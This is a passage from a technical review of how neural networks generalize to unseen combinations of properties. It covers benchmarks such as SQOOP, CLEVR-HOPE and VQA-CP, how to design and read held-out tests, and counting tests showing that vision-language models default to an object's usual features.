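In the tree layout, the A module and the B module each receive the picture, and the relation module receives their outputs. The designers intended the first two modules to locate the symbols and the third to compare the locations without regard to which symbols they were. In the chain layout, the A module passes its output to the B module, which passes its own output to the relation module.

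The tree solved every version of the test, including the one with a single partner. The chain scored barely above 50% with one partner and did badly even with 18, although it did well when training included all the pairs. The modules were the same in both layouts, so the connections must explain the difference. A likely reason is that the B module in a chain takes the previous module's output as its input. If B was paired only with A in training, the output of an F module is unfamiliar input. In a tree, the B module always works from the picture, so a new pair of symbols doesn't change the kind of input it receives. This resembles Geiger and colleagues' condition for a fair test, in which every step receives each of its possible inputs during training.

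To test whether training could find the tree layout without someone choosing it, Bahdanau and colleagues gave networks both the tree and the chain and let training adjust the weight on each. With one partner and an initial weight of 10% on the tree, networks stayed with the chain and scored 68% or 52%, depending on the type of module. With an initial weight of 90%, they scored above 99%. With 18 partners, even the networks that started at 10% reached about 95%, so greater variety partly made up for a poor starting point.

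The researchers also fixed the tree but had the modules learn which words to read. The table compares this version with MAC and with the version in which they assigned the words by hand.

| Network | 1 partner | 2 partners | 18 partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 86.3% | 90.8% | 99.5% |
| Tree, learned word assignment | 72.8% | 97.2% | 99.8% |
| Tree, word assignment by hand | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

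Adding a second partner is the smallest change that can weaken the link between the two symbols. With this change, nine of ten runs of the tree that had to learn its word assignment became nearly perfect, and the other got 26% of the questions wrong. MAC gained much less from the same change, so the number of pairings a network needs depends heavily on its design.

*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix, 2021) used handwritten digits that varied in color, size and lighting as well as in which digit they showed. The researchers varied how many of the 450 possible combinations appeared in training but kept the training set at 210,000 items. All the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations, but accuracy on new ones could be very low when training covered few combinations.

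The best networks had one module for each group of related tasks, such as all the questions about color. Networks with a single module for everything did worse, as did those with a separate module for every color and every digit. Splitting the work helped most at the stage that turns pixels into features, which earlier module networks had usually left as one shared component. A plausible reason is that a shared component can mix up properties that occurred together in training, while a component for a single color gets too little variety in its training data. D'Amario and colleagues supplied the correct layout in every case, so their results show which modules work well when arranged correctly.

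SQOOP remained difficult for newer designs. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) trained several networks on it, including a transformer and their own SyncNet. Each SyncNet module carries a changing internal signal, called a phase, and modules exchange more information when their phases match. All the networks were nearly perfect on familiar pairs, no matter how few partners the symbols had. On new pairs, SyncNet scored 72.9% with one partner, 81.1% with two and 96.3% with four. The next best network scored about four to six percentage points lower in each case. With eight or more partners, the better networks performed about equally well.

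SyncNet's lead over its rivals is little evidence that matching phases helps. Willems and colleagues replaced the phases with a mechanism that matches modules by their content, and this version scored 72.5% with one partner, a difference from the original well within the variation between runs. They credit the division into modules rather than the phases. Giving all the modules the same internal weights lowered the score to 67.0%, though this also made the network smaller. The comparison with rivals also leaves out MAC, which scored 86% with one partner in 2018. That is higher than SyncNet's score, though the two papers may have used different training settings.

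### Twenty-nine missing pairs

SQOOP changes the variety of combinations while keeping the amount of data fixed. CLEVR-HOPE, introduced in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), changes both. It uses the rendered objects of CLEVR, which come in two sizes, two materials, three shapes and eight colors. For each of 29 pairs of properties, such as "rubber cylinder", it has a separate training set that excludes every picture and question involving that pair.

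They trained LXMERT, a transformer for images and text with about 209 million adjustable weights, on 25,000, 200,000 or 560,000 of the remaining items. One version started from pretrained weights and the other from random ones. Every network got the same number of weight updates, so those with less data went through it more often.

The gap between accuracy on questions about familiar pairs and accuracy on questions about the missing pair, averaged over the 29 pairs, leveled off at 5 to 6 percentage points as the data grew. For example, when the missing pair was "rubber sphere" and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues increased the training set from 200,000 items to 560,000, the pretrained network improved from 95.1% to 97.5% on familiar pairs but stayed at about 81% on the missing one.

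The average hides a large difference between kinds of pair. Where six pairings of the two properties exist, as with material and shape, the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. Where 16 or more exist, it was usually close to zero. An earlier draft by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gives the gaps for each combination of properties. These are the pretrained network's gaps after training on 560,000 items:

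| Properties | Possible pairings | Gap in points | Example of a missing pair and what it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and material | 4 | 13.3 | "large rubber": rubber is always small, metal comes in both sizes |
| Material and shape | 6 | 9.7 | "rubber cylinder": cylinders are always metal, two other shapes come in both materials |
| Size and shape | 6 | 6.7 | "large cylinder": cylinders are always small, two other shapes come in both sizes |
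| Material and color | 16 | 2.0 | "rubber cyan": cyan objects are always metal, seven other colors come in both materials |
| Size and color | 16 | 0.9 | "large cyan": cyan objects are always small, seven other colors come in both sizes |
| Color and shape | 24 | 0.5 | "cyan cylinder": cyan objects still have two shapes, cylinders still have seven colors |

The last column shows the connection with the size experiment, where "square" always went with "small". In every row but the last, removing one pair likewise means that some word always goes with the same value of the other property. A network could therefore learn to answer that cyan objects are metal without checking. When seven other colors appeared in both materials, it mostly didn't rely on this shortcut. When only one or two other words appeared with both values, it did much worse, as FiLM did with two shapes in the mixed training.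 The CLEVR-HOPE results suggest that many more shapes might have helped FiLM, though LXMERT is a much larger network whose image component had already learned to recognize objects.

The gaps are also smaller than FiLM's because ignoring one word in a CLEVR question often doesn't reverse the answer. The other objects and properties in the question can still lead to the right answer.

The difficulty remains even with simple questions and scenes. When each picture showed a single object and the question was only whether it matched the pair, the average gap still leveled off at 6 to 8 points. In this test, the pretrained network was almost perfect on familiar size-and-material pairs, but it scored 76% when "small rubber" was the missing pair, barely above the 75% it would have got by always answering "no".

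A group can have a near-zero average gap and still include a hard pair. The pretrained network scored 97.3% on familiar pairs but 91.5% on "gray metal", which belongs to a group with 16 pairings. A few of the gaps in the table may also be too small, because for some pairs one of the three runs appears to have failed to train at all. Such a run scores badly on both tests, which brings the average gap closer to zero.

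### Variety or color

Color is one of the properties in every group with 16 or more pairings. The low gaps might therefore mean that color is easy for networks to recombine, not that variety helps. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their earlier draft. The table offers some support for it, because the gap varies with the properties even when the number of pairings is the same. With six pairings, the gap was three points larger for material and shape than for size and shape.

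Berlot-Attwell and colleagues later tested variety directly by training networks on 4, 8, 16 or 24 pairings of only color and shape. Networks trained on fewer pairings had larger gaps. Color can't explain this, since every network had to recombine the same two properties.

The test doesn't establish that 16 pairings would be enough for other properties. CLEVR has only two sizes and two materials, so researchers can't vary the number of size-and-material pairings much without adding sizes or materials. But the direction of the effect is convincing, particularly because the networks saw fewer examples of each pairing as variety increased. Results on SQOOP, which has no colors, also support it.

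### When more pictures cannot help

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, compared variety and amount of data using images without sentences. Their networks identify two properties of an image, such as color and shape. Each property has n possible values, giving n × n combinations. In training, each value occurs in k combinations, and the test uses the remaining combinations. For example, with three colors, three shapes and k = 2, the network trains on six of the nine combinations.

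In that small setting, networks were close to 100% correct on familiar combinations and much worse on new ones. On colored handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78%, to below the one in three expected from guessing. The likely reason is similar to FiLM's default. If no 7 was red in training, a network that uses color to help identify digits will rule out 7 whenever the digit is red, so it will misidentify a red 7. In each dataset, though, accuracy on at least one property fell by only 3% to 17%.

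To test the effect of more data, Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training set, using three values per property and only one combination for each value. On two of the datasets, the set grew from 7,500 pictures to 30,000. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones.

This is weaker evidence than it appears that more data doesn't help. If every red object is a square and every square is red, a network can't learn from the labels which of its two answers depends on the color and which on the shape. Even a billion pictures with the same three combinations wouldn't change that. CLEVR-HOPE is more informative, because its networks had many other pairings to learn from and still stopped improving on the missing one.

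Accuracy on new combinations did rise with variety, both when the properties had more values and when each value occurred in more combinations. Networks did no better than guessing when training covered less than about a tenth of the possible combinations. They reached 60% to 80% accuracy with moderate coverage, and above 90% on most of the datasets when training covered more than three-quarters.

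The well-trained networks also represented pictures in a simpler way. Inside a network, a picture becomes a list of numbers, and in these networks the list for a red square was close to the sum of one list for "red" and another for "square". Uselis and colleagues prove that if this holds exactly, and the lists for the different values are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to identify all the others. The idea is simple subtraction:

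blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

One combination per value isn't enough for this, because no shared value links one combination to another. The original training set for "big" and "small" had the same defect, but the mixed one didn't. There, "big square" could in principle be worked out from "small square", "big circle" and "small circle", yet FiLM still failed on it. The proof concerns pictures, so applying it to sentences is only an analogy, but it shows how few combinations a network needs if its representations are well organized.

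But this organization appeared clearly only after networks had seen most of the combinations, so a network that would need only two combinations per value has usually already seen far more. Uselis and colleagues found that pretraining on a large collection of images partly supplies the organization in advance. With two combinations per value, the best of the pretrained networks they tried was more than 90% correct on some properties in every dataset, but none was perfect, and all of them improved when trained on more combinations.

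Most possible adjective-noun pairs are missing from LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned pictures. Plausible phrases such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" occur rarely or never. Adding more pictures of the same kind increases the counts for common pairs but does not necessarily fill in the rest.

### How far the seen cases determine the missing one

The number of pairings is only a rough guide to whether a network can work out a missing one, which also depends on what the seen pairings imply about it. Gray (2026) studied this in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, using small transformers and a rule with the same awkward property as the size sentences.

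The transformers had to predict rows of black and white cells. The color of each cell depends on three cells in the row before, and changing any one of those three always reverses the color. Gray hid one of the eight possible three-cell patterns, so the transformers never received a correct answer for the cells that pattern determined.

A learner that relies on similarity has to get the hidden pattern wrong, because the patterns most like it differ in one cell and all have the opposite answer. Gray proves that several standard similarity-based methods score 0% on the hidden pattern. The same problem affects "small circle", whose nearest neighbor is "big circle".

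The transformers had another source of information. They predicted several rows in succession, each from the one before, so a mistake on the hidden pattern caused mistakes in later cells for which they did receive the correct answer. A mathematical check confirmed that two successive rows fully determine the hidden answer, while one row doesn't determine it at all.

Even so, the transformers usually failed at first. After 50 passes through the data, only eight of 80 runs had learned the hidden pattern, and average accuracy on it was 10.6%, far below chance. With 220 passes, 47 of 60 runs succeeded on patterns they had initially failed to learn. More training helped a great deal here, where the data already contained the information needed to learn the pattern.

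With another rule, each cell depends on five cells, which gives 32 patterns. Gray hid eight of them, and all ten runs succeeded, with an average accuracy of 96.7% on the hidden patterns. Gray attributes the improvement to having 24 visible patterns instead of seven, but the new rule is also easier to guess from similar cases, which could explain the improvement too. Hiding more patterns under the same rule is a better test, and it made learning harder, with a sudden drop once about half were hidden. Under a third rule, however, the transformers still reached 97.1% with three-quarters of the patterns hidden, so the share of patterns that must be visible depends on the rule.

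Variety did not help transformers that predicted only a single row, without the later rows. They scored 63.1% on the hidden patterns of the 32-pattern rule, about what they would have scored by always giving the more common answer. They saw the same 24 patterns as before, but nothing connected those patterns to the hidden ones. The same was true of FiLM's original training on "big" and "small".

In a second experiment, Gray used the 49 ordered pairs that can be made from seven operations on whole numbers. In each run, the transformer trained on 48 of them. It had to identify the two operations from an example and then apply them to a new number. On each of the four missing pairs that Gray examined closely, it did better than the similarity-based methods, most of which scored 0%. But accuracy fell by about half when the training data covered just as many pairs but left out the intermediate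 results of the calculation, which help show what each operation contributes.

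## How to build and read a test with held-out combinations

A test can reveal a default only if it includes items that the default gets wrong. FiLM's per-noun default did not lower accuracy on seen pairs and gave mostly wrong answers on unseen ones, but a default that depended on something other than the noun could have passed both tests. Test builders therefore need to know which default they are looking for, and readers need to rule out other causes of a low score.

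### What each kind of split exposes

A split divides a dataset into training items and test items. The standard test uses a random split, which leaves every regularity of the training data in place. Withholding word pairs from training exposes a per-noun default if the default answers those pairs incorrectly. Two older tests, VQA-CP and CLEVR-CoGenT, reverse one regularity of the training data.

| Split | What changes between training and test | Default it exposes | Default it can miss |
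|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing systematic | None | Any default that fits the training data |
| Withheld word pairs | Which modifiers go with which nouns | One rule per noun | A constant answer, if "true" and "false" are balanced in both tests |
| Reversed answer frequencies (VQA-CP) | Which answers go with which opening words | A constant answer per type of question | A rule that depends on an object in the picture |
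| Reversed color palettes (CLEVR-CoGenT) | Which colors go with which shapes | A link between a shape and certain colors | A link between other properties, such as size and material |

In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2018), Agrawal, Batra and colleagues built VQA-CP ("Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors") from the VQA data. They grouped the questions by opening words and correct answer, so all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" formed one group. They put each group entirely into either training or testing. In one version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Both parts had the same kind of images, and nearly all the words in the test questions also occurred in training.

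The researchers trained each model once on the original data and once on the rearranged data. These are the accuracies for the second version of the dataset:

| Method | Original split | VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Network that sees only the question | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Neural module network | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Stacked attention | 52.0% | 25.0% |
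| MCB, winner of a 2016 competition | 59.7% | 36.3% |

The first method should score zero on VQA-CP, because no test question shares both its type and its answer with a training question. It scored 8.8% because the people who supplied the answers sometimes disagreed. On yes-or-no questions, MCB fell from 78% to 41%, which is worse than random guessing. MCB still did much better overall than the network without images, so it can't have relied on the question alone.

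*CLEVR* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2016) includes a test with two conditions. In condition A, cubes are gray, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In condition B, cubes and cylinders swap colors. Spheres come in all eight colors in both conditions.

After training in condition A, a stacked-attention network named the colors of cubes and cylinders correctly 85% of the time in that condition and 51% of the time in condition B. Its accuracy on the colors of spheres hardly changed, so the images in condition B weren't simply harder to see. Its accuracy on the material of cubes and cylinders fell less, from 90% to 81%, and the other networks' accuracy on material didn't fall. The training data contained metal cubes and red metal objects, so a red metal cube was new only in its combination of color and shape.

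A network that named only colors it had seen with each shape would score 0% on the cubes and cylinders in condition B. If the stacked-attention network recognized colors equally well in both conditions, it followed that default on roughly 40% of these questions (1 − 51/85). The default was much stronger in FiLM, where it determined almost every answer.

Later models did better. *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports 97.4% over all questions in condition A and 83.5% in condition B. The gap also depends on what the model has to produce. In *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019), where models had to find an object from a description, the gap was very small for models that drew a box around the object and larger for models that marked its exact outline. These scores date from 2016 to 2019, so they are more useful for understanding the tests than for judging current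 models.

### Control scores

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what cruder methods score on the same items. Four controls cover the main possibilities for sentences with a modifier and a noun:

| Control | What the method can use | Result in the experiment with "big" and "small" |
|---|---|---|
| Constant answer | Nothing | 50% on seen and unseen pairs |
| No image | The whole sentence | No better than 50%, because each pair is true and false equally often |
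| Noun only | The picture and the sentence without its adjective | 85% on seen pairs, 15% on unseen pairs |
| Modifier only | The picture and the sentence without its noun | About 65% on the full dataset, if the method compares the object with everything in the scene |

Researchers can run the last three controls by deleting a word from a trained model's input or by training a new model without the word. Deletion shows whether the trained model uses the word, while retraining shows how much of the test a model can solve without it. The 15% and 85% come from deletion, and the question-only scores on VQA-CP come from retraining.

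One control can reveal a cue that another misses. On CLEVR questions about whether something exists, such as "Are there any cubes to the right of the red thing?", always giving the most common answer scored 50%, but a network given only the questions scored 60%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that questions with longer descriptions more often had the answer "no", since fewer objects fit "large red cube" than "red cube". On counting questions, always giving the most common answer scored 35% and the question-only network scored 42%. Stacked attention scored 52%, so access to the image added only about ten points.

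The baseline can also be well above 50%. In the simplest test in CLEVR-HOPE, the dataset that withholds one pair of properties at a time, always answering "no" scores 75%. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues report that, with enough training data, more than 93% of the combinations of model and missing pair beat 75%. Most of the models had therefore learned something about the missing pair, but a score of 80% would be only a fifth of the way from the baseline to a perfect score.

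A simple remedy is to report accuracy separately for items whose answer is "yes" and items whose answer is "no". A model that always answers "no" is then easy to spot, because it scores 0% on the "yes" items and 100% on the "no" items, for an average of 50%.

### How methods can game a reversed test

When answers that were common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa, a method can score well by favoring answers that were rare in training. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, demonstrated this on VQA-CP with a method that ignored the image and used only the opening words of the question. It counted the training answers for each type of question, then picked answers at random, giving rare answers a higher probability than common ones.

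This guessing method got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 73% for the best published method in the comparison, and 49% of the number questions, compared with 31%. It scored almost zero on the remaining questions, called "other", because they have too many possible answers for such guesses to work.

They also altered UpDown, a standard model that represents a picture as a set of detected objects. One version gave the model's second choice instead of its first, which usually reverses the answer to a yes-or-no question.

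Another version received extra training examples that paired questions with randomly chosen pictures. Training lowered the score of the usual correct answer on these examples, because that answer had no basis in the picture. This is meant to make the model look at the picture, but when applied strongly it can also teach the model to avoid common answers.

To check for this, Teney and colleagues set aside 8,000 items from the VQA-CP training data. These items have the same answer frequencies as the rest of the training data, so they show how much accuracy each method loses on familiar questions.

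| Method | Yes/no, VQA-CP test | Yes/no, items set aside from training | "Other", VQA-CP test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers at training frequencies | 26% | 70% | 3% |
| Random answers at reversed frequencies | 83% | 55% | 0% |
| UpDown | 43% | 79% | 44% |
| UpDown with its first choice removed | 82% | 44% | 22% |
| UpDown with random pictures, strong setting | 84% | 64% | 44% |

The random pictures nearly doubled UpDown's score on yes-or-no test questions but made no real difference to "other" questions. With a weaker setting, the score on "other" questions rose by two points, while the score on the familiar ones fell by about two. That may be a small real improvement, but it is hard to see in the overall score because the gains on yes-or-no questions are much larger.

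Most earlier studies couldn't detect this trade-off because they measured ordinary performance by training a fresh copy of the model on the original VQA data. "Yes" and "no" are about equally common there, so reversing their frequencies has little effect. The strong setting lowered UpDown's score by less than three points on that measure, but by more than ten on the items set aside from VQA-CP.

VQA-CP has no separate validation set, so many researchers also used the test set to choose settings or decide when to stop training. This can favor a method that reverses frequencies, even if nobody designed it to do that. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, measured the effect on a method called SSL with their own tests. SSL beat UpDown by 0.2 points when they used the test data to choose the version of each model, but lost by 1.2 points when they used ordinary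 validation data. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues left validation sets out of CLEVR-HOPE to discourage such tuning, and advise choosing settings on ordinary CLEVR.

The test with "big" and "small" has the same weakness. A network that learned to check whether circles are small and squares are big would do very well on the unseen pairs, even though its default would be no better than FiLM's. Testing the same trained network on both sets of pairs fixes this, because a reversed default fails on the seen pairs.

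### One split catches one kind of shortcut

Even a real gain on a reversed test may be limited to the regularity that the test reverses. Dancette and colleagues built VQA-CE (VQA-CounterExamples) to test whether models rely on rules that combine words with objects in the picture, such as answering "tennis" when the question is about sport and the picture shows a racket. The counterexamples, used only for testing, are 63,298 questions from the original validation data on which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer.

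A simple classifier that combined the rules scored 42% on the whole validation set and, by construction, 0% on the counterexamples. It still scored between 22% and 23% on VQA-CP, so reversing the answers for each type of question had left some of these rules usable.

Methods that had done well on VQA-CP, such as LMH and CSS, barely improved the UpDown model on the counterexamples. LMH discourages answers that are predictable from the type of question, and CSS adds synthetic training examples.

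| Method | VQA-CP | VQA-CE counterexamples | Questions that at least one rule gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 39.7% | 33.9% | 76.7% |
| UpDown with LMH | 52.1% | 34.3% | 73.1% |
| UpDown with LMH and CSS | 59.0% | 34.4% | 62.1% |
| UpDown with random pictures | 55.4% | 34.4% | 76.2% |

Combining LMH and CSS gained 19 points on VQA-CP and half a point on VQA-CE, but lost almost 15 points on the questions that the rules can answer. These models trained on the original VQA data, so they had no reversed frequencies to exploit.

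UpDown's overall accuracy on the validation set was 63.5%, about 30 points higher than on the counterexamples. Shortcuts may not explain the whole difference, because the counterexamples include fewer questions with the answer "yes" or "no", which are easier to guess. The models' wrong answers are better evidence of shortcuts. One rule gives the answer "surfing" when the question contains "doing" and the picture contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. It applied to 55 validation questions and was wrong on about seven. UpDown and ViLBERT, a model pretrained on captioned pictures, both answered "surfing" to all 55.

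Dancette and colleagues chose this rule because it closely matched the models' answers, so it isn't evidence of how common such errors are. But it shows why it is useful to check which wrong answer a model gives. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so every error looks the same. When there are thousands of possible answers, a model that repeatedly gives the wrong answer predicted by a default is unlikely to be doing so by chance.

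Si and colleagues built VQA-VS, which has nine test sets, each for a different kind of cue. The cues include the type of question, a keyword, a pair of keywords, an object in the picture, and combinations of these. To build each set, they took a large random test set, grouped its questions by cue, and selected the questions with rare answers from groups in which a few answers dominated. For example, if most questions with the keyword "banana" have the answer "yellow", a question about a green banana could go into the keyword set. The training data keeps its natural answer frequencies, which makes it harder for a model to score well by simply reversing them.

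UpDown scored 65% on the random test set and between 32% and 57% on the nine special sets. Adding LMH raised its VQA-CP score from 41.6% to 52.0% but lowered its average over the nine sets from 46.8% to 45.9%. LMH raised the score on the question-type set by about a point and lowered the score on the keyword set by about a point. A variant of LMH aimed at the wording of the question slightly raised the keyword score and lowered the question-type score.

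The choice of test can also change which model looks best. The pretrained model LXMERT scored 47% on VQA-CP, five points below UpDown with LMH. On VQA-VS, LXMERT scored highest on all nine sets and averaged almost eight points more than UpDown with LMH.

The nine sets aren't independent, since 79% of the items in the question-type set are also in the object set. Rare answers may be difficult for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. But a model that improves on one set and gets worse on another probably hasn't learned to answer from the evidence in general.

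### Answers the model never learned to give

A model may score zero on new combinations simply because it had no opportunity to learn the correct output, though the score may look like an extreme default. In *Complexity Induction*, Abramov (2026) trained small image classifiers on pictures of three shapes in four colors. Each of the 12 combinations had its own label, such as "red-circle" or "blue-triangle", and its own output. The classifiers had no information that "red-circle" and "red-triangle" had anything in common.

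Abramov withheld two combinations from training. In every run, the networks got more than 99% of the familiar combinations right and 0% of the withheld ones. The usual training method raises the output for the correct label and lowers the others. Since "red-circle" was withheld, it was never the correct label, and training only lowered its output.

To find out whether the network could still recognize red circles, Abramov retrained only the last layer, using mixed labels. A mixed label gives the most credit to the correct class and divides the rest among classes that share part of its name, so the label for a picture of a red triangle also gives a little credit to "red-circle". Training still included no pictures of the withheld combinations, but accuracy on them rose from zero to an average of 77% for one withheld pair and 41% for another.

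The earlier layers must already have contained much of the necessary information about color and shape. The mixed labels also indicated which classes shared a color or shape, so the network didn't learn this on its own. Accuracy with the retrained layer also varied a lot between combinations, with 84% on yellow triangles but only 10% on blue ones. This is one researcher's experiment with simple artificial images, but the reason for the original score of zero applies to any classifier with a separate output for each combination.

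FiLM's low score can't have this cause, because its only two outputs, "true" and "false", were both correct for many training sentences about each shape. VQA-CP is a less extreme case. The 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers, so a model restricted to them will get the other 4% or so wrong, however good its visual reasoning is.

### Held-out items that are easier or harder

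New combinations can also differ from familiar ones in difficulty. In *PĀṆINI*, Debnath and Choudhury (2026) trained a transformer to predict the geometry of robot movements and robot bodies from a sequence of rules. For movements, the held-out test used familiar steps in new orders. The average error was lower on new orders (0.012) than on familiar ones (0.044).

The difference arose because the familiar sequences included a step that rotates a tool about a randomly chosen axis, which is hard to predict, and the held-out sequences didn't. The model hadn't become better at new orders. Debnath and Choudhury also found that sequence length couldn't explain the difference.

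For robot bodies, the error rose more than 200-fold, from 0.0002 to 0.043. But the training bodies had three to six legs with one or two segments each, while the test bodies had seven or eight legs with three segments each. The model faced numbers outside its training range as well as new combinations, so the increase can't be attributed to the combinations alone. In both cases, the model identified the rules perfectly, so reporting only that score would have made the result look like a complete success.

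You can check whether one test is harder than the other by training a second copy of the model on all the combinations and comparing its scores on the two tests. FiLM did about equally well on the original and reverse pairs after training on 16,000 items that included both, so a difference in difficulty can't explain its drop from 85% to 15%.

### Combinations that leak into training

A combination held out of the training pictures may still appear in the training questions. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues point out that CLEVR-CoGenT restricts the colors of objects in the training pictures but not the words in the questions, so a training question can mention a red cube even though no training picture contains one.

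This leak could raise or lower the score. Reading "red cube" might help the network process the phrase later. But if the question is whether there are any red cubes, the answer in condition A is always "no", and a network could learn to give that answer whenever it reads the phrase. It would then do worse in condition B even if it could recognize red cubes. CLEVR-HOPE avoids both problems by removing each withheld pair from the questions as well as the pictures.

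Pretraining makes leaks harder to prevent. LXMERT's object detector had been trained on other pictures, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that it may already have learned to detect some of the properties. Both versions of LXMERT used this detector, including the one whose other weights started out random.

A researcher can withhold a combination from the examples in a large language model's prompt, but the model's pretraining texts may already contain it. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) calls this problem combination leakage. The model may therefore score high on supposedly new combinations that it was trained on, so a high score is weak evidence of compositional generalization.

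Xu and colleagues propose a test that withholds no items. They show a model all 16 cases of a small puzzle and have it write a program that reproduces them. In the puzzle, each letter of a four-letter string controls four cells of a grid. A correct program that uses a separate rule for each letter scores 100, and one that lists all the cases scores 0. The language model o3-mini averaged 96 when each letter controlled a row, but less than 1 when each controlled four scattered cells. Its programs for the scattered cells were almost always correct but mostly listed the cases. The test partly avoids leakage, though writing down a rule is a different ability from applying one to a picture.

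### A procedure, with invented scores

Five checks can usually separate a default from these other causes:

1. Calculate the score of a constant answer on both tests, and train a network without the images.
2. Make sure that training included every answer the test requires, and search the training text and any available pretraining data for the withheld combinations.
3. Train a second copy of the model on all combinations, to find out whether the two tests are equally difficult.
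4. Calculate what the suspected default would score on the unseen combinations, and compare this with the model's score.
5. Delete or swap the modifier while keeping the picture the same, and see whether the answers change.

Suppose a network judges sentences about pictures of rooms. Its training sentences describe doors and boxes only as "open" and windows and drawers only as "closed". Every object in the pictures is clearly one or the other, and each sentence is equally likely to be true or false. The unseen pairs swap the two adjectives, and each test has 1,000 items. All the scores in this table are invented:

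| Invented measurement | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 88% | 21% |
| Always "true" | 50% | 50% |
| Network trained without images | 50% | 51% |
| The network, with the adjective deleted | 87% | 17% |
| The network, with the noun deleted | 52% | 49% |
| Second copy, trained on all pairs | 90% | 84% |

A score of 21% is too far below 50% to be luck, because the standard error is under two points. Constant answers and cues in the text can't explain it either, because both controls stay near 50%. Training used both "true" and "false" for every noun, so the network could give the right answers. Suppose also that a search finds none of the unseen pairs in the training text, and that the network had no pretraining.

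The second copy scored six points lower on the unseen pairs than on the seen ones, so the unseen pairs are somewhat harder. That difference is much too small to explain a drop of 67 points.

A per-noun default fits the results much better. If the network can tell open objects from closed ones in 84% of the unseen items, as the second copy can, ignoring the adjective would give a score of 16%. By the formula from the section on scores below chance, the actual score of 21% suggests that the network followed the default in about 93% of its answers. Deleting the adjective barely changes the scores, while deleting the noun reduces them to about chance. If swapping the words "open" and "closed" for the same pictures also leaves about 93% of the answers unchanged, other explanations are unlikely.

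The same 21% could have a different explanation if the control scores were different. If, for example, the second copy had also scored about 20% on the held-out pairs after training on correctly labeled examples of them, the first thing to check would be the test's answer key.

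## When large vision-language models answer from what objects usually look like

A large pretrained model shown a picture of a blue banana and asked its color may still answer "yellow". The error doesn't come from unfamiliar words, since "blue" and "banana" both appear many times in its training data and it can interpret a question about either. Withholding word pairs, as Pezzelle and Fernández did, therefore wouldn't expose this kind of object default.

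FiLM made almost the opposite mistake. It judged the circle's size fairly well but ignored the adjective, so it answered the wrong question about the picture. A model with an object default answers the question it was asked, but it gives the object's usual property instead of the one in the picture.

A model that always gives the usual answer from memory would score 100% on ordinary pictures and 0% on pictures altered to make that answer wrong. Researchers can therefore compare ordinary and altered pictures much as they compared seen and unseen pairs for FiLM. Because questions about counts and colors have several possible wrong answers, researchers can also check whether a model's errors match the usual answer.

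### Counting legs, stripes and ears

*Vision Language Models are Biased* tested five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) with questions about altered pictures. For the animal pictures, the researchers had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and add one leg to each. They discarded unclear results by hand, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. Other pictures showed an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, a flag with a star missing or a chessboard with an extra row. The questions were worded neutrally, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

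All five models identified and counted everything correctly in a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17%, and the best model, o4-mini, reached 20%. They were correct on about 1% of the three-legged birds and 2.5% of the five-legged mammals. About 76% of their answers, or roughly nine in ten of their errors, would have been correct for the usual version of the object.

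Models can evidently get the expected answer from the rest of the picture as well as from pretraining. One set of pictures showed grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The researchers had invented the grids, so the models couldn't have memorized them, but for the odd cell the models often gave the number that fit the pattern.

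Low scores could also mean that the models are bad at counting. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, point out that the earlier test included high counts, which vision-language models often get wrong even when there is no usual answer to mislead them. They kept most of their own counts small. Their dataset has 554 pairs of generated pictures, and the pictures in each pair differ only in the number of one part. A rabbit might have two ears in one picture and four in the other, or a car might have four wheels in one and six in the other. The researchers checked every pair by hand.

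They tested 16 models. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are proprietary. The other 14 are free to download: Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 in three sizes each, plus Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. For each picture, the model chose among four numbers, which always included the true count and the usual one.

| | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of the 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
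| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary pictures but below average on altered ones. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B scored highest on altered pictures, with 64.6% and 62.1%. (31B and 27B are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, or adjustable weights.) Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, though in Gemma 3 they did worse.

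On altered pictures, the models chose the usual count 39.1% of the time and another wrong count 11.4% of the time. The usual count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. The results were similar when the models wrote a number instead of choosing one. The models do default to the usual count, but much less strongly than FiLM does.

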